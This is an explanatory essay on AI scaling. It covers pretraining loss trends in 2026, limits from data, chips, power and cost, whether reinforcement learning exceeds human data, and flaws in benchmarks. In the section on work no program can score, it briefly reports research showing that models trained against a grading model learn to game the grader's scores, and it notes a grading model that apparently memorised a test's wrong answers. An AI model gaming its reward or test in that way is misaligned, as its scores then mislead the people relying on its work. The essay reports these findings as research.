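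The small test set is a weaker objection than it sounds, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually easy or hard file shifts all the scores together. Random error would push some models' scores up and others down, so it wouldn't easily produce a run of falling values.

I would worry more about what the test set contains — or rather, a reader should, since it consists only of code.

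Putting more code into the training mix, which Raschka mentions as one of the dull decisions that still bring gains, will lower a model's loss on a code test without necessarily improving the model at anything else. And if AI tools wrote some of the test code, later models trained on more AI-written code would predict it more easily. Ivanov's results for open-weight models are somewhat reassuring, because they were much the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture.

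OpenAI's curve probably did accelerate, though by how much is doubtful. The best evidence that the acceleration isn't purely an artefact is Anthropic's curve, which was measured on a different test text and also bends in 2026.

### What caused it

The least exciting explanation is that OpenAI caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that this should be the default explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years, and by then it had a backlog of ideas and far more chips than its last big run had used. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, and the largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a couple of larger runs in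 quick succession.

This account includes both delayed research and larger runs, and we can't separate their effects using the published figures. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the new models fell further along the old curve, the cause would be larger runs, but if they fell below it, OpenAI would have found better methods.

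AI may also have done some of the research. According to 虎嗅网, one researcher who worked on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra said that a key insight came from a discussion with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another had an idea for an algorithm that worked only after a change Codex suggested. These are anecdotes, and 自由時報 reports that Pachocki attributes the progress of 2026 mainly to long-running research and computing power, and less to automation.

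METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside study of the question, but it covers Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check how much of it would apply to OpenAI.

The explanations lead to very different forecasts. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.152, or about 0.04 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, that long-run average is the sensible rate to project, and a released model would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half. At the rate since February, it would take about five months. The unreleased model, at 0.732, is almost halfway to 0.70, which favours the faster rate a little, but a backlog could easily last for one more model.

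On the evidence so far, catching up explains most of the break. It fits the timing and what OpenAI's leaders have said, and it explains why the break is sharper at OpenAI than at Anthropic. If the fall continues at the recent rate through 2027, it will be hard to explain by catching up.

### Why other measures show no matching break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own version, the METR Capability Index, shows a break in early 2026. If the models suddenly got better at prediction then, their test scores might be expected to jump as well.

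The ECI's growth did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the growth rate of the best score nearly doubled, at about the time reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread of comments, breaks the trend down by company. It finds that progress sped up at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. So OpenAI's fastest improvement on tests began in the middle of the period when its loss was barely moving.

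On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Both indexes let a model write as much as is useful, so improving either ability raises the score. The mix of the two in OpenAI's models has changed over time.

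A capability index could rise by 15 points in one year because models learn to reason at greater length, then by another 15 the next year because their pretraining improves. The index would rise in a straight line, while the loss would stay flat in the first year and drop in the second. GPT-4o and o3 fit the first year of this example. They had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). OpenAI has also said that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

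The explanation is weakest on timing, because the total could stay on a straight line only if the gains from longer reasoning slowed just as the gains from pretraining arrived. That would be a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and chips from reasoning to pretraining. METR calls the idea a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports.

It does suggest testing the models when they have to answer immediately. If METR's researchers are right, those scores should show the break that the indexes don't. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI reported on 10 November that its models' ability to do complex reasoning without writing it out has risen as their loss has fallen. That is consistent with the researchers' view, but it doesn't establish a break in early 2026.

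### Running out of text

The loss curves show that pretraining was still working in late 2026, though it could soon stop for lack of data. According to the November 2026 report from AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, scaling is running short of data and costs too much. These are separate objections, and the formula from 2022 helps address both.

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives the standard estimate of the text supply. They put the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for quality and for training on good text repeatedly. They expected the biggest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

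Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimates that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the model would have about 41 trillion weights and need 820 trillion tokens, more than twice the estimated stock. On Epoch's central figures, then, text would run out before training reached that scale, which gives some support to AI100's view.

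But the shortage matters surprisingly little at that scale. With only 300 trillion tokens, a company could spend the same computing power on a model 2.7 times larger. The published constants give a loss of 1.733 for that model, compared with 1.727 with unlimited text. With the corrected constants, the difference is even smaller. The main drawback is that a model with 110 trillion weights would be very expensive to run. Increasing its size further would barely reduce the loss, since even an infinitely large model would stay at about 1.726 without more data.

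Synthetic data, meaning text that models write, is the obvious supplement, but training on it can lose rare words. Suppose a word makes up one token in a thousand. If a model writes a thousand tokens and the next model learns only from those, there is a 37% chance that the word doesn't appear, and then no later model trained this way can learn it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that repeating this over several generations destroys the rarer parts of the distribution.

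That experiment mostly replaced the human text at each step, which no company would do. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added the synthetic text to the original, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), the models did not collapse. To be useful, though, synthetic text must also contain information that the original lacked, for instance because a program checked which of a model's answers were correct. The estimate of 300 trillion also leaves out a great deal of video, audio and private text.

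### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it was growing about sixfold a year. If training runs grow in line with chip sales, the hundredfold increase that halves the remaining loss takes about five years at today's pace, and would have taken two and a half at the 2023 pace. A company can make its training runs grow faster than chip sales by giving a larger share of its chips to one run, but only for a while.

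Better methods help too. Anson Ho and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that still holds, better methods multiply effective computing power by 2.8 a year. With the growth in chips included, the increase would be sevenfold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take under two and a half years.

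In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected that a single site could supply a training run with one to five gigawatts of electricity by 2030. In September 2026 the institute listed the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts, which is already close to the bottom of that range. The top of the range is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Companies can also spread a run over several sites, but they must then move huge amounts of data between them.

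Money may be the tightest limit, because easing any of the others takes money. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and at that rate would pass $1 billion by 2027. Five more years of the same growth would bring it to about $80 billion for one model. AI100's second complaint, that scaling costs too much, is therefore plausible as a forecast. But whether $80 billion is too much depends on what the model can earn, which depends on what it can do, and the loss doesn't measure that.

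None of these limits has any connection to human ability. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model would stop at a loss of about 1.82 if the web held a hundredth of the text it does, and at 1.70 if it held a hundred times as much as it does. Where pretraining runs short depends on how much people happened to write online, how many chips the factories can make, and how long investors stay patient. The inputs could run out while models are still worse than a typical adult at most things, or long after they have passed every expert.

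## Can reinforcement learning take a model beyond its human data?

Pretraining needs more and more human text, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training material. A company only has to supply problems and a way to check the answers. Supporters think this frees a model from the limits of what people know. Sceptics reply that the model only gets better at using what it already learned from people.

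### How a model learns from its own attempts

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes, say, eight solutions, and a program scores each one 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used method, then works out how hard to push each solution up or down:

push = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an adjusted score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to other problems.

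Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers without showing it solutions. Pretraining rewards the model for naming Sydney as Australia's capital as often as people make that mistake, but reinforcement learning gives "Sydney" a zero every time. An approach that no human writer would have tried gets full marks if it reaches the right answer.

If all eight attempts fail, though, every score equals the average, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on the hardest problems, which are the ones the model could learn most from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, for example, a group of eight will contain no success 99.2% of the time. The model has to be fairly good before reinforcement learning can improve it, and pretraining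 on human text makes it fairly good.

### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained one of the networks in its first AlphaGo on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against itself.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It was given only the rules and began by playing at random. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. This search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The researchers then trained the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, which improved the next search.

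The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves about 60% of the time, better than the self-taught network did, and at first it was the stronger player. The self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network that trained for 40 days went further:

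| Program | What it learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Self-play only | 5,185 |

So in Go the human data was unnecessary, and a network that only imitated it ended up weaker. But Go is unusually well suited to this method. A computer can play millions of games a week, the rules determine who won, and even a game between two random players has a winner to learn from. A language model that types random words will never prove a theorem, so it has to start from human text. That leaves open how far reinforcement learning can take it from there.

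### The gain in language models

OpenAI trains its o-series models, which include o1 and o3, with large-scale reinforcement learning on their step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan set OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
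| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three losses are nearly equal, probably because the models share a base. The best outside guess, from AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI built them by further training existing base models such as GPT-4o on automatically graded problems. GPT-4.5, which improved through a much bigger pretraining run, gained 10 points over GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22.

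Epoch AI reports that the best score on the public version of the index rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning, and has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At the slower pace, a gain of 22 points would have taken almost four years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's version of the index uses different tests.

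The 22-point gain can't all be due to reinforcement learning. The reasoning models also write far more before they answer, and AI Futures Project thinks OpenAI fine-tuned them on high-quality examples too. Anthropic's models show a smaller gain of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic has progressed faster since late 2025 because reinforcement learning is having the effect on its models that it had on OpenAI's in 2024.

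### Did the base model know it already?

A higher score doesn't prove that the model has learned anything new, because the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) may already have been able to solve the same problems but rarely did. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

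On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

With one attempt the trained model looks four times as good, but with a hundred the base model is far ahead.

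In practice, researchers draw *n* attempts at a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and work out the chance that a random *k* of them would include a success:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 to 32 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They used six mathematics tests, from school word problems to the AIME, an American olympiad qualifier, and ran smaller comparisons on code and on problems with pictures. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics tests and 1,024 on the AIME. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts.

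In one run, the researchers tracked a 7-billion-weight model on the problems it was training on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as people then practised it, makes a model find the base model's good answers more reliably but adds no new ones. This fits Pachocki's view that most techniques other than pretraining make use of what pretraining has already produced.

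In 2016, DeepMind had similarly found that the original AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had learned from self-play. The team guessed that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single move.

### Problems with the test

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, so a high pass@1,024 on this exam doesn't prove much by itself. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. In five of the six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one valid argument. The same pattern appeared in the coding tests, which are very hard to pass by luck. Guessing therefore explains at most part of the result.

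Xumeng Wen and colleagues took the objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME at every *k* they tried.

A bigger problem is that pass@*k* means little on long tasks, where small errors add up as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps, and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is below one in 10⁴⁵. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, the chance becomes 37%. The base model could already do each step, but nobody could have sampled enough attempts to find the whole proof. So even if reinforcement learning only makes existing skills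 more reliable, it could still produce a model that solves problems no person has solved.

### Longer training, and the results of 2026

Yue and colleagues trained small models for a few hundred steps and left open whether more training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps. Its 136,000 training problems included mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some kinds of puzzle where the original had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already good, pass@*k* at high *k* stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

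Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then solve some problems that combined three or more, which it had not been trained on. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same two-step problems didn't have this effect. The operations had meaningless names, so these problems can't have appeared in the model's pretraining text.

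The newest results suggest that the narrowing comes partly from a flaw in the training recipe. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training makes the model rely on one approach and lose others that sometimes worked. The paper's remedy preserves those solutions but doesn't add new ones.

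Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with written solutions from a teacher. They let models with 7 or 8 billion weights attempt each problem 256 times to find the limit of their ability. They then gave each model solutions to 20 problems near that limit, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models on three mathematics tests, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The result shows that a few dozen worked examples can help a small model solve problems it had failed on every attempt. Because the new ideas came from a teacher, it doesn't show that a model can exceed everything it learned from.

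These experiments use models far smaller than those the leading companies sell. On the evidence so far, short training runs on familiar mathematics mostly improve skills the model already has, while longer runs on varied problems add some new ones.

### What it costs

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns on computing power. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared OpenAI's charts of how scores rise with more training and with longer answers. A gain that took 100 times as much computing power when answering took about 10,000 times as much in training. Combining this with other researchers' estimates, he estimated that reinforcement learning needs roughly a millionfold increase in computing power to match the gain pretraining gets from a hundredfold increase.

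Companies could afford such multiples early on because they were spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If it takes 1% of a model's training budget, increasing it a hundredfold only doubles the total. Once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 50 times larger. Ord expected the cheap gains to end at about that point.

Part of Ord's explanation is how little feedback the model gets. In pretraining it learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and get a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining.

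But a fixed disadvantage can't make returns diminish faster. If every gain takes 10,000 times as much computing as in pretraining, a hundredfold increase still produces the same improvement as it would in pretraining. Reinforcement learning would have to become less efficient as training continues, and to some extent it does. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of steps, total computing grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the computing allows only ten times the steps. This would double the number of tenfold increases in computing needed for a given gain, whereas Ord estimates that the number triples.

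Ord's figures also depend heavily on one company's charts of its scores on one mathematics exam. OpenAI's long run of progress without better pretraining doesn't refute him, since reinforcement learning still used little compute for much of that time. Now that pretraining is improving again, outsiders can't easily tell how much reinforcement learning still contributes.

### The S-shaped curve

Devvrit Khatri and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure these returns in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), at a cost of more than 400,000 hours of graphics-card time. They fitted each training run with

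*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)ᴮ)

where *R* is the average success rate on problems held back from training, *R*₀ is the rate at the start, and *C* is the computing power spent. *C*ₘ is the amount that gets the model halfway, *B* sets how steep the climb is, and *A* is the upper limit. With invented values of 21% for *R*₀, 61% for *A*, 10,000 hours for *C*ₘ and 1 for *B*, the model reaches 41% after 10,000 hours, 57% after 100,000 and 61% after a million. The last 900,000 hours buy about three points.

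The curve worked well as a forecast. The team used the early part of a run to predict the score an 8-billion-weight model would reach after 100,000 hours.

*A* is the limit for one model with one recipe on one set of problems, not for reinforcement learning in general. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% just by doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely. A larger model and longer answers also raised it. A company whose run is flattening near *A* should change the recipe instead of buying more chips.

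Any success rate also has to level off at or before 100%, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. And *A* is not measured relative to human performance. On easy problems, 61% might be worse than a typical adult would do, while on unsolved problems it would be better than anyone in the field has done.

### Work that no program can score

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton say they think models can go beyond human data by learning from the world. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They want agents that act over months or years and learn from results such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. They would rather reward a cake recipe based on the judgment of someone who has eaten the cake than of someone who has only read the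 recipe.

Models are showing early signs of learning from practice while in use. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. However, a board game has a clear result, which most work lacks.

There is little evidence from outside checkable work. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, but Epoch AI warned in April that those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning problems, five chances to submit working code and no other tools. Epoch AI has too little earlier data to rule out a speed-up on WeirdML, but suggests that companies hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of set-up. If that is right, the gains didn't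 extend even to a similar kind of programming.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics alone. When they used reinforcement learning, the model also improved on other kinds of task. When they trained it to imitate worked solutions instead, it often lost some of its general ability. But those other tasks could also be scored, and nobody knows how to run the same comparison for good judgement.

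Companies can replace the checking program with another model that grades the work. This extends the method to essays and medical advice, but the model being trained then learns to get high scores from the grader. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large model's scores as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller graders to predict them. As a language model trained against one of these graders, its score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while its score from the grader kept rising. Larger graders delayed the fall. Automatic checks can also be faulty. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company thinks flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents.

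Waiting for real results avoids the grader, but it is slow. AlphaGo Zero became unbeatable by people after 4.9 million games, which it played in three days. A company, by contrast, gets one result from a ten-year strategy, after ten years, and even then it can't be sure the strategy was the cause. For that kind of work, a model will have to rely mostly on what people have written and on whatever carries over from problems with checkable answers.

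## What flat curves on individual tests show

Even in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, scores on many tests have stopped rising. People often cite charts of these scores as evidence that AI has reached a ceiling.

A curve of test scores can be flat for four reasons. The best models may already get nearly every question right. The answer key may contain errors. The models may still be too weak to answer any of the questions. Or the method may have reached an error floor, a rate of mistakes that more scale can't reduce. Only this last reason would mean that the method has a limit.

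Some flattening comes from the way scores work. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs and looked for a formula linking computing power to scores on 12 tests. They settled on

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*ᵅ

where *Q* is the share of correct answers after subtracting what guessing would earn, *C* is the computing power spent on training, and *A* and α are constants for each test. Using only their smaller runs, they predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power to within about two percentage points on average.

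Suppose that on a test with four options per question, each tenfold increase in computing power halves −log *Q*, starting from 8:

| Computing power | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% |
| 10,000,000 | 95% |

Each row represents the same amount of progress under the formula, but the curve looks flat at both ends. Someone who saw only the first two models would conclude that computing power doesn't help, and someone who saw only the last two might conclude that it had stopped helping.

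### Tests that are used up

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based tests. For each test they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divided it by the standard error, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. With *R* for the result, their saturation index is

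index = e^(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

That count depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions, which is meant to keep very large tests from dominating. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the formula treats the test as having 20 questions. This gives a standard error of 9.5 points and an index of 0.84, or high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an index of 0.03, or low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions on their own data, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same category, out of five. The order of the tests hardly changed, though, so the ranking is more trustworthy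 than the claim that nearly half of them are saturated.

The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so five models stuck at 30% would look as saturated as five at 98%. Akhtar and colleagues call a plateau at low scores stagnation, and accept that in practice it's often hard to distinguish from saturation.

Older tests were somewhat more likely to be saturated, at 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those under two, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to make saturation less likely, although only four of the tests had secret questions.

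### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose 6% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A perfect model will disagree with the key on those questions and score about 94%. The curve will flatten there no matter how much better the models become.

A faulty answer key also hides progress before that point. If a model's true accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, it makes half as many mistakes. But its score rises from 90.2% to 92.1%, so its apparent error rate falls by only a fifth.

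Human experts can't score above 94% on such a test either, unless they make the same mistakes as the person who wrote the answer key. If experts and models both level off there, the chart will seem to show AI stopping at exactly the human level.

A score well above 94% would be suspicious, because the model would have to be reproducing wrong answers. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a possible case. Land flagged doubtful questions using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard questions are and how able the test-takers are from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The answer key was wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged questions and for 3% of the rest. One leading model built to grade other models' answers agreed with the key's wrong answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, so it may have learned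 the test. Land also found that new tests often copy questions from old ones, including the mistakes.

Correcting a test's answer key can show whether a model had memorised the old one. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts rechecked a test in which models identify the meaning of a word in a sentence, and changed 211 labels. On those items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. A model repeating the old labels from memory would have scored lower after the change.

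The most thorough audit covers physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists, mostly at Yale, examine answers by GPT-5.6 Sol on six tests. They traced 308 apparent errors to their causes:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or wrong answer in the key | 194 |
| Grading software rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| The model was wrong | 19 |

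In one case, the software gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the same number written as √6*P*/18. Another question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts audited the questions. The whole increase comes from the experts removing 86 of the 202 questions, since the model got about as many right afterwards (91) as before (95). The increase therefore depends on the experts having judged those 86 questions correctly, and they could see the model's answers when they judged them.

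A test of condensed matter theory gives stronger evidence. The auditors repaired 29 of its 50 questions and dropped only one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

This doesn't mean that AI has mastered physics, since a model can get top scores on a test of questions with known answers long before it can solve the subject's open problems. Ansari and colleagues also set GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

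### Models too weak to start

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports what looks like a much harder limit. Marín gave 250 mathematics questions to 12 models from two families, Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and covered high school mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. The largest model had 30 billion weights, 240 times as many as the smallest in its family. All 12 models scored between 19% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But on simple arithmetic, accuracy rose with size from 2.4% to 31%.

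Marín ran the experiments in January 2024, on models that were already old. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU as a whole ten months earlier. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 got 98.1% on the college mathematics questions, which leaves almost no room for later models to improve. Marín's line was flat because the models were small and had little training, not because the method had reached its limit, since GPT-4 and o1 are also language models built on transformers. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.

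Marín takes the scores below 25% as a sign that the models had learned a bias towards wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that they tended to pick the same letter each time. A model that always answers "A" gets a score equal to the share of questions whose answer is A, which could easily be 20%. This tendency would also explain why models of such different sizes did equally badly.

### How a smooth fall in loss becomes a jump

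In Marín's result, the models' loss on the same questions fell by 31%, yet their accuracy didn't change. This happened because of how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into marks.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how multiple-choice tests are scored. The scoring software takes the model's probabilities for the next token, keeps only those for the listed options, and rescales them to add up to one. The model gets a point if the correct option has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise.

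Here are four invented models, from smallest to largest, answering one question:

| Model | Correct option | Most tempting wrong option | Other two options together | Loss on the correct option | Correct option's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2% | 4.61 | 17% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 4% | 3.22 | 22% | 0 |
| 3 | 15% | 25% | 5% | 1.90 | 33% | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | 5% | 0.92 | 53% | 1 |

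The loss falls steadily as models get larger, but the score on a question stays at zero until the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the tempting wrong one. Accuracy on a test will stay flat and then jump if many of its questions reach that point at about the same model size, but will climb gradually if they reach it at different sizes.

Predicting the jump also requires knowing how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. For about 90% of the questions, the correlation between computing power and the log of the correct answer's probability was above 0.75. After they rescaled the probabilities over the listed options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and fewer still did when they measured accuracy.

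In Marín's experiment, the loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. If each answer was a single letter, a model with no mathematical ability could get a loss of 1.39 by giving A, B, C and D a probability of 25% each. Even Marín's best model had a higher loss than that. The models could have achieved the whole improvement just by learning that a letter was likely to come next, so the falling loss isn't evidence that they were getting closer to solving the problems.

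When Krajewski and colleagues tested their formula's predictions, they left out any run that scored within five points of guessing, because differences between models in that range are mostly noise.

### Fitted error floors

To find out whether a method has a real floor, researchers fit a curve to its errors and see where the curve levels off. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, did this for models that answer questions about images. They tested 26 models from five series, with language networks of 1 to 72 billion weights, on four sets of detailed pictures at various resolutions. The formula is much like the one for pretraining loss:

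error = *e* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*R*ᵝ

Here *N* is the size of the language network, *R* is the number of tokens the image becomes, and *e* is the error floor. The software tries 55 values of *e* between 0.1% and 99.9%. For each value, it fits the other constants to the measured errors. It then keeps the combination with the smallest total squared error.

The median floor, meaning the share of questions that models of this kind would always get wrong, was 0.1% for both reasoning tasks and perception tasks, such as reading a sign. That was the lowest value the software could choose, so more than half the fits showed no sign of a floor. The average floors were higher, at 15.5% for reasoning and 7.3% for perception, because a minority of the estimates were high. Five of the 15 reasoning fits and five of the 25 perception fits gave floors of 20% or more.

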